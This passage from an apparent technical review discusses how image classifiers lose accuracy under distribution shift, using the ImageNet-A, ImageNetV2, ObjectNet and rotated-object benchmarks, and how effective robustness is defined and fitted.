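Drawings count as a natural shift because they are unmodified images, apart from the flipped and rotated copies in ImageNet-Sketch. People made the drawings for their own purposes, with far more variety than a list of programmed corruptions could produce. Hendrycks and colleagues count ImageNet-R as a real-world shift for this reason, and they use it as evidence that gains from synthetic augmentation can carry over to such shifts. Taori and colleagues found that model accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch broadly follow the same trends as on their other natural shifts between datasets. Ponnock (2026) still uses this classification in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, which puts ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A in a "natural-shift suite" with ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

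The case against is that the shift is artificial, even though the images are natural, because researchers created it by selecting exactly the pictures that the ImageNet organizers had excluded. A wildlife camera will not photograph an origami fox, and a classifier that sorts parts in a factory does not need to recognize cartoons. The correct label can also be less clear. A plush bear could count as a bear, but ImageNet also has a class for teddy bears. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a change in what the label means, which would be concept shift rather than covariate shift.

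"Natural" fairly describes where these images come from, but not how often a classifier will receive them. ImageNet-R is a plausible test of performance in use for a program that sorts pictures from the web, where drawings and cartoons are common. Such pictures are also common in web-scale training data, which raises a separate problem. For a program that only receives photographs of real objects, a low score suggests that it relies on cues that may fail elsewhere, but doesn't predict its error rate.

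### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used only photographs and removed the easy ones through adversarial filtering. A model classified a large pool of candidates, and the researchers kept only those it got wrong. Unlike the usual adversarial examples, these photographs are unaltered.

The researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes that would be serious mistakes to confuse, such as Persian cat and candle. They downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where users post and identify wildlife. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat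 with lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students selected clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students selected 80. The complete test set has 7,500 images.

The manual check is essential because filtering also raises the proportion of mislabelled pictures. When a classifier correctly recognizes a mislabelled picture, its prediction doesn't match the label, so the filter keeps the picture. If 1% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures had the wrong label and all of them passed the filter, they would make up about 9% of the 8,925 that remained. The researchers estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of the final images correctly, which suggests that most of the images are correctly labelled and recognizable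 to people.

The errors seem to have many causes. The classifier labelled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. It also associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Reliance on texture and colour contributes to some errors, but training with stylized images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. After fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A, the network's accuracy on the remaining 20% was still below 2%.

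### The bend in the ImageNet-A curve

Filtering images with one model changes how all the other models rank on the test. The table lists the ImageNet-A accuracies reported by Hendrycks and colleagues beside each model's ordinary accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2 | 1.1 |
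| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 76.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 6.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 79.3 | 10.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, ordinary accuracy rises by almost 20 points, but ImageNet-A accuracy barely changes. The weaker models score close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes, because the filter removed the photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and these include most of the ones the weaker models can classify. Even a newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering gets only 2.2%.

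The curve gets much steeper above ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that, among highly accurate models, each point gained on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They measured ImageNet accuracy on the 200 classes used in ImageNet-A, where ordinary classifiers already score about 90% or more, so one point is a large share of the remaining errors. The rise is gentler just above ResNet-50 when ImageNet accuracy is measured on all 1,000 classes. ResNeXt-101 scores 3.2 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 8.0 points higher on ImageNet-A.

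The position of the bend depends on the filter. ResNet-50's fall from about 90% to 2% mostly reflects how the researchers chose the photographs, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would fail on new pictures from Flickr. Comparisons with similar models are also unfair to ResNet-50, because a network with the same overall accuracy but different mistakes would score higher on ImageNet-A without being more robust in general. Models well below the bend score too close to zero to be ranked usefully.

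Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A with Swag, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense reasoning about text. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. They take this as further evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A improved more slowly. The best model in the final version of the ImageNet-A paper, DeiT-base, scored 28.2%, far above ResNet-50 but far below the students' estimated 90%. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, a type of network without the convolutions ResNet-50 is built on. A very different design therefore also misclassifies many of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, which supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that image classifiers share weaknesses.

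## Why does accuracy fall on a fresh copy of the ImageNet test set?

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure behind the first. They tried to avoid any distribution shift, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, who picked the ImageNet-A photographs because a classifier got them wrong. Existing models should have scored about the same on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set, but every model Recht and colleagues tested scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower.

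### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht and colleagues first built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Its pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails filed under about 75,000 search keywords. They traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and drew new pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords matters because the classes have odd contents. For example, the most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber". One author chose pictures under the original labelling instructions, and another rejected unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures, they had a test set of 2,000 images, called CIFAR-10.1.

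ImageNetV2, the new test set, has 10,000 images, ten per class. They come from Flickr, which the original ImageNet organizers also used, and were uploaded during a similar period to the original images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. Each grid included at least six images from the original validation set, so the same workers judged both old and new images.

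Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1. On ImageNetV2, even the best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts most of the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the original test set, this gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. Its actual score on the new test set was 67.0%. The table compares the line with the scores of six models.

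| Model | Old accuracy (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 11.8 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

### Three possible gaps

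Let S be the old test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. If L is a model's error rate, the difference between the two test results splits into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first part is the adaptivity gap. Researchers have compared and tuned models on the same validation images for years, so L_S may be lower than the error L_D on fresh images from the same distribution. The second part, the distribution gap, is the effect of any difference between D and D′. The third, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is random error from sampling the new test set. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval is at most plus or minus one point, so sampling error cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

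Comparing many models' scores helps separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which one model's scores cannot do. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning on the old test set. If that tuning had mainly fitted them to its particular images, their gains would shrink on new images, and a line fitted to new accuracy against old accuracy would have a slope below 1. The slope is 1.11 on ImageNet, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.19, and 1.69 on CIFAR-10, so a one-point gain on the old test goes with a larger gain on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the distribution gap causes most of the drop, although they concede that overfitting could have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount without changing the slope.

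The slope is also sensitive to the scale. Recht and colleagues get a better fit after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. They offer a simple model of why this works. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill a. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(a − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy on the whole test set is

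Φ( (a − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Two test sets with different values of μ and σ then give a straight line on the probit scale. If the new images were harder by the same amount on that scale for every model, and that amount took ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, AlexNet would lose 13.6 points and PNASNet 10.1, which is a slope of about 1.13 on the ordinary scale. A uniformly harder test would therefore produce a slope slightly above 1. Such a slope rules out severe overfitting but not mild overfitting, and it doesn't show that better models are more robust. Later work uses similar fitted lines to define effective robustness, a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its accuracy on the original test set predicts.

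Recht and colleagues tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10, where training takes little compute. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, but this accounts for less than one percentage point of a typical drop of eight or nine. Retuning a network's settings for the new test raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training set barely improved accuracy on the other half. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

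### Selection frequency

On ImageNet, the way researchers filter the photographs turned out to matter a great deal. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who said that it shows the given class. At least ten workers judged each candidate. Recht and colleagues used the results to build three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool, and removed wrongly labelled images from each by hand:

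- MatchedFrequency copies the distribution of selection frequencies that the workers gave the original images of each class. It is the version that researchers usually mean by "ImageNetV2".
- Threshold0.7 contains images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
- TopImages contains the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
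|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

On a test set of only the easiest images, the models slightly exceed their original accuracy. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images in MatchedFrequency. But MatchedFrequency's average selection frequency is at least as high as the original set's, and models also lose accuracy on Threshold0.7, whose average is much higher. These results are inconsistent if selection frequency measures how easy an image is.

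### Why matching on a noisy measure admits harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in the matching itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each image has a true selection frequency s, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate, ŝ.
2. The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter, so most have a high s. The new Flickr candidates had not, and many have a low s.
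3. Suppose an old image and a new candidate both score ŝ = 0.75. The candidate comes from a pool with many low values, so its score is more likely to be a lucky overestimate. The old image's score is more likely to be an underestimate.
4. Matching the two by ŝ therefore pairs old images with new ones that are, on average, harder to recognize.

This is Bayes' rule, p(s | ŝ) ∝ p(s) p(ŝ | s), with a different prior p(s) for each source. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time and will look the same as the coins that always do. Only flipping them again can reveal the difference, but the average of 0.73 for MatchedFrequency came from the same readings used to select the images.

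They also worked out a simplified case in which both sets of true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With n workers per image, the replica's distribution is a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s)

Here α and β set the shape of the Flickr curve. If both are 2 and the number of workers, n, is 10, the replica is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. More workers reduce the Flickr share, but no finite number removes it.

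Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, so ImageNetV2 went from two points ahead to more than four behind. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the new study paid workers more and screened them. Those changes are unlikely to explain the reversal, because workers could not tell which dataset an image came from. The original data are consistent with the new result, since repeating the matching with five workers' judgments instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

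To correct the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated what the models would score if ImageNetV2 had the same selection frequencies as the original set. Reweighting by the new 40-worker measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements are still noisy, so some bias remains. A standard statistical correction, the jackknife, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on the curves chosen for the fitted model, although changing their number of parameters made little difference. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that other biases explain more of the drop, such as some workers selecting more images than others regardless of class.

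The correction by Engstrom and colleagues also weakens the evidence against overfitting. The slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it is no longer clearly above 1. However, both papers attribute most of the drop to harder images, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how those images entered the new test set despite the matching.

### Are the new images harder for people?

Recht and colleagues seem not to have published a direct reply, but all four co-wrote Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, which compares models with five trained people on both test sets. The five, who also co-wrote the paper, studied the 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 images from each set, with 100 training images per class for reference. To make the scoring fair, the team reviewed every answer and counted any valid label for the image as correct. They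 call this measure multi-label accuracy.

ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the best model, trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. The five people's scores changed by less than one point each. With 1,000 images per set, the change in each person's score has a margin of error of about two points, so people's accuracy may have dropped slightly, but a drop as large as the models' is not plausible. Shankar and colleagues found that even on images people typically labelled within a minute, the best model fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, while no person's score fell by more than a point.

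This result can be consistent with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured, because the two studies tested people under very different conditions. A marketplace worker scans 48 photographs at once for a small fee, while the trained labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. An awkward photograph can therefore have a low selection frequency among marketplace workers and still be easy for a trained labeller to recognize. A classifier could likewise be equally accurate on both sets.

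### Wrong labels and multiple labels

Top-1 accuracy counts only one label per image as correct, but a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a mouse and a mug, all of them ImageNet classes. When Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label, the models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points on the new test set, compared with 11 to 14 points under top-1 scoring.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that most of the drop comes from counting only one label per image as correct. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points under the usual score and by 0 to 11 when any valid label counted, with 78 models losing less than one point. But the extra labels come from different projects, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) for the original test set and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer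 Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) for ImageNetV2. These labels give more than one valid class to 16% of the old images and 48% of the new ones. Shankar and colleagues, who judged samples from both sets themselves, found more than one valid class in 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. More generous labelling of ImageNetV2 would raise scores on that set alone and shrink the measured drop, so Shankar and colleagues' figure of 5 to 8 points is the safer estimate.

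The relabelling study *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that recent models' gains are substantially smaller on its new labels than on the original ones, and raises the possibility that the field has started to overfit to quirks of the labelling procedure. ImageNetV2 cannot test this because Recht and colleagues copied that procedure, so a model that had learned its quirks would benefit on both test sets.

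The most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), covers all 50,000 validation images. It found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and 3.8% show no ImageNet class. Four earlier relabelling projects that it lists for comparison put the share with several labels between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original aim of labelling every visible object, however small. Bad labels account for only some of the models' errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewers judged nearly half of the top models' remaining mistakes to be correct answers, but about 40% were obviously wrong.

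Volkov and colleagues also estimate label errors in ImageNetV2. On the 6,801 images where two strong models gave the same answer, that answer contradicted the label 11.15% of the time, compared with 4.74% on the original set. They treat the excess, 436 images, as a lower bound on the number of wrong labels. This assumes that the two models are as reliable on the new images as on the original ones, which is the point in dispute. If the new images are harder for models, some of the 436 are mistakes that both models made.

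### What kind of shift is it?

ImageNetV2 is a natural shift because its images are unmodified. It has no label shift, since the classes are equally represented in both the original test set and the new one. CIFAR-10.1 has a slight label shift, with 8% ships instead of 10%, but balancing the classes did not change the best model's drop in accuracy.

Most of the measured drop on ImageNetV2 seems to come from a subpopulation shift. When images are grouped by true selection frequency, the new set has more images in the low-frequency groups, and restoring the old proportions removes about 8 of the 11.7 points. The other 3.6 points could come from differences between images within a group, labels, or some overfitting to the old test set, but the existing data are not enough to separate these causes.

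## What happens when background, rotation and viewpoint are controlled?

ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects. Paid workers took the photographs, following instructions on where to put each object, how to turn it and where to hold the camera. Recht and colleagues had copied ImageNet's collection procedure and could not fully explain why accuracy fell. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues instead varied background, rotation and viewpoint at random so that they could measure how much each one matters.

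### How the workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues listed 420 common household objects and dropped those that are hard to move (beds), dangerous to handle (fire alarms), too rare (golf clubs) or unsuitable for other reasons. This left 313 classes with about 160 images each. ImageNet includes 113 of these classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it.

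The workers came from Mechanical Turk and used their own phones in their own homes. Each photograph took about a minute and a half:

1. The worker picks an object from a list of ten, which favours classes that other workers choose less often.
2. The app asks for one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), all picked at random.
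3. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, shows how to turn the object. The app then draws the box over the camera picture, and the worker lines the object up with it.

The app described the objects in words because a sample photograph might have steered workers towards, for example, one kind of chair. It used rough sketches only for forks and spoons. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

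Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and rejected almost half. In 23% of the images the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Another 20% came from workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds. The reviewers kept pictures that were hard to recognize unless they clearly broke the instructions.

### Why randomize, and why forbid tuning?

People who share photographs online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a dining room. Barbu and colleagues treat such spurious correlations as confounds, as in a scientific experiment, and try to remove them by random assignment. If b, r and v are the background, rotation and viewpoint, and y is the class, the design aims for

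Q(b, r, v | y) = Q(b) Q(r) Q(v)

so that the setting gives no information about the class. The real photographs only approximate this. Some objects will not balance upside down, workers held some objects more often than others, and many classes still have typical colours.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence (copied in Hugging Face's *objectnet / LICENSE*) forbids tuning the parameters of any model on it. Barbu and colleagues argue that a classifier can learn a new dataset's regularities from a few images per class. A tuned model's score would then partly measure its familiarity with ObjectNet. The licence also requires images posted online to keep a one-pixel red border, which makes it easier to find ObjectNet pictures that have leaked into a training set.

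### The drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). All scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet, roughly three to four times the drop on ImageNetV2. Newer models did better on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap between the two showed no sign of closing.

To explain the drop, Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by setting. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The best and worst settings differed by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They report that keeping only the better settings brings accuracy most of the way back to its ImageNet level.

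This ranking exaggerates the differences, because some room will score highest by chance even if rooms don't matter. Each class has only about 40 photographs per room. At ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%, the standard error for one room is about 7 points, so chance alone would put the best of four rooms nearly 15 points above the worst on average. That is about as large as the whole reported effect of background. For the three viewpoints, with about 55 photographs each, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. Barbu and colleagues warn that the lower ranks for rotation contain few images per class. Ranking the settings on half of the images and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this bias.

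The comparison between ImageNet and ObjectNet is not randomized either. ObjectNet also differs in its cameras, indoor lighting and the particular objects people own, and any of these could account for part of the 40 to 45 point drop in accuracy.

Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on its images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class and to 50% with 64. They consider these gains small compared with those on other datasets, and conclude that the controls make ObjectNet difficult. But the 21-point gain with 64 images is about half of the original drop, so a good part of the loss seems to come from differences that a new last layer can learn.

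### Is clutter the cause?

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often show several. Top-1 accuracy on both datasets gives no credit for naming one of the other objects. Barbu and colleagues had described ObjectNet images as easy in this respect because the objects are centred and many backgrounds are uncluttered. Borji thought ObjectNet was more cluttered than ImageNet but had not counted the objects.

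For the final version of *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran classifiers on the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole images, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own code achieved on whole images. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same code for both. On whole images, that code scored below the published figures, possibly because it did not average predictions over altered copies of each image. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

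Borji estimates that even if cropping images to the object's box added 30 points to the best published result, ObjectNet accuracy would still be at least 15 points below ImageNet accuracy. Clutter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. Cropping removes other objects, cuts away the background and enlarges the object all at once, so the gain of 20 to 30 points can't be attributed to clutter alone. Borji also compared cropped ObjectNet images with whole ImageNet images, and cropping might have raised the ImageNet scores too.

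Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test set. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand holding them, and a pet food container that can be identified only by its printed label. In a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, seven people scored about 95% when asked which objects were in a scene, but naming everything in view is easier than choosing the one object that the label refers to.

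Object detectors, programs that locate and name several objects in a picture, should cope better with clutter than classifiers. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet images. Average precision fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet for one detector, and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. This suggests that unusual views and settings matter as well as clutter, but each image had only one annotated object, so a detector could lose points for correctly finding a second.

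### Rotation alone

Computer graphics allow a stricter test, in which only the rotation changes. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 27,540 images of 17 three-dimensional models, including a jeep, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. They turned each object about one axis at a time in front of three backgrounds, one of them plain grey. Across 38 networks, accuracy on the rotated objects was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower than on the same objects within 10 degrees of upright, and 29.5 points lower on average. Accuracy fell most when an object was turned 90 degrees out of the image plane.

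The network with the smallest drop, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million images. This network and the other top performers did better when the natural background was removed. Weaker networks did worse when only the background was rotated, which suggests they used it as a cue.

Abbas and Deny also combined rotation about all three axes with a change of size. The drop then ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points, and for most networks a simple product predicted the result well:

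P(correct, rotated and rescaled) ≈ P(correct, rotated) × P(correct, rescaled)

If a network has 80% accuracy on rotated objects and 70% on rescaled ones, it should reach about 56% on objects with both changes. Tests that vary one factor at a time can therefore understate the loss when several change together, as they do in ObjectNet.

The drop was much smaller on real objects. CO3D is a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects, which doesn't show something like a bench upside down. On these videos, the networks scored on average only 5.2 points lower than on the same classes in ImageNetV2.

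Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made the most recent comparison with people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed 147 rendered images, without backgrounds, of 51 kinds of object and asked for a choice between two labels, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
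| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

Each object appears both upright and rotated, with nothing else in the picture, so only the rotation can explain a difference between the columns. The size of the networks' drop is less certain because Ollikka and colleagues used Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 to choose the images, and it misclassified 45 of the 96 rotated ones. On the other 51, the five networks averaged 80.0%, while people were still close to 100%. The wrong label in each pair was also usually one of EfficientNet-L2's top predictions, which probably made the choice harder for similar networks.

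Gemini's result shows that a model can match people on this task, although the study does not establish whether this is due to its design or its training data. The last three models in the table date from 2024, and later ones may do better. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) still finds that performance declines as the view moves away from the reference views, but it tests segmentation, which assigns a class to each part of an image, and uses vision models such as DINOv3.

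### The worst of twenty video frames

Researchers can use video to keep almost everything in a scene the same. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two test sets from existing video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust with 1,109 videos and YTBB-Robust with 2,030. They picked a random anchor frame from each video and took up to ten frames, about a third of a second, on either side. Four trained annotators compared every neighbouring frame with its anchor. They discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the label was wrong or the object, background or blur had visibly changed.

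The score is strict. If N_k(a_i) is the set of accepted frames within k frames of anchor a_i, and L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then

accuracy_pm-k = 1 − (1/n) Σ max L(f(b), y_i), with the maximum over b in N_k(a_i)

"pm" stands for "plus or minus", and n is the number of anchors. The maximum selects the frame where the classifier does worst, so one mistake in twenty similar frames counts as a failure for the whole set.

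| Model | Test set | Anchor accuracy (%) | Worst-frame accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | YTBB-Robust | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | YTBB-Robust | 91.4 | 82.0 | 9.4 |

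Shankar and colleagues report median accuracy drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The 10-point figure is hard to reconcile with their full results, where most models lose 13 to 19 points. An adversarially trained model loses somewhat less but starts from a lower accuracy.

These drops of 10 and 16% overstate the rise in errors per frame, because a single wrong frame counts as a failure. A classifier with an independent 1% chance of error on each frame would misclassify at least one of twenty frames about 18% of the time. Real errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so this example only illustrates the effect. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) used a less strict measure, and the best classifiers it tested lost only about 3% over a similar interval. The stricter score is more useful for a program that brakes a car on a single frame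 than for one that combines its answers over a second of video and can tolerate one bad frame.

Large changes in the scene don't seem to explain the result. For a fine-tuned ResNet-152, the annotators' review reduced the drop by only one or two points. But the test cannot show which small change caused a mistake, because movement, focus and video compression all vary slightly from frame to frame.

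### What control buys and what it costs

Controlling background, rotation and viewpoint lets researchers identify what causes a network's answer to change. If the answer changes when Ollikka and colleagues rotate an object, the rotation caused the change. ObjectNet supports the same inference for photographs of real objects, but only for the factors its instructions randomized and only if the analysis accounts for chance.

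Controlling background, rotation and viewpoint makes ObjectNet's mixture of pictures artificial. Every setting gets roughly equal weight, so a chair on its side in a washroom counts about as much as an upright one in a living room. A phone app or household robot is unlikely to receive pictures in those proportions. Barbu and colleagues conclude that accuracy in many applications is likely to be much lower than ordinary test sets indicate. Lower accuracy is plausible, but ObjectNet's drop of 40 to 45 points does not predict how far accuracy would fall in any particular application.

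A developer who knows how often each setting occurs in a particular application could reweight the results to match. The reweighted results would still not cover anything the workers could not photograph safely at home, including large furniture, live animals and things fixed to a wall, or homes in other parts of the world that differ from theirs.

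## How is robustness told apart from plain accuracy?

A model can beat another on a shifted test set because its accuracy drops less under the shift, or because it is a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B gets more of the shifted images right, but it loses 14 points while A loses 5, so they would call A more robust.

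Models that do better on the ordinary test set usually do better on the shifted one too, so a new training method can raise accuracy on ObjectNet without making the model any better at handling unusual backgrounds or viewpoints in particular. Comparing how far each model's accuracy drops between the two test sets doesn't fully solve this, because the drop can also shrink as models improve. On ImageNetV2 it falls from 12.5 points for AlexNet to 10.7 for PNASNet, although neither model has any special protection against shift.

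### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues compare each model with what an ordinary model of the same accuracy would score. Let acc1(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc2(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose accuracy on the ordinary test set is x. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected score:

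ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f))

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2 can serve as a simple β. For a model with 80% accuracy on the original test set, it predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If the model scores 70.6%, its ρ is +2.0 points. The model is still far from fully robust, because its accuracy drops by 9.4 points instead of the predicted 11.4.

Suppose the shifted test set in the first example were ImageNetV2. The line predicts 68.6% for model A and 79.7% for model B, so ρ would be +6.4 points for A and −3.7 points for B.

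### Fitting the baseline

To fit β, Taori and colleagues use only "standard" models, which had no robustness intervention and no training data beyond the usual 1,000-class ImageNet set. They first convert every accuracy p to the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Researchers then fit a straight line, logit(acc2) = a · logit(acc1) + b, and convert its predictions back to percentages. The logit scale stretches the two ends of the range, so a rise from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as one from 50% to 55%. It also keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%, whereas the simple ImageNetV2 line predicts a negative accuracy for any model below 18%. The probit scale has much the same effect.

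*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports one such fit for the standard models' average accuracy over several natural shifts, with a slope a of 0.76 and an intercept b of −1.49. A model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should then average about 35% on the shifted sets, and one with 90% should average about 54%. The second model should therefore score about 19 points higher under shift because it is 14 points more accurate on ImageNet, without any gain in effective robustness.

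### Relative robustness

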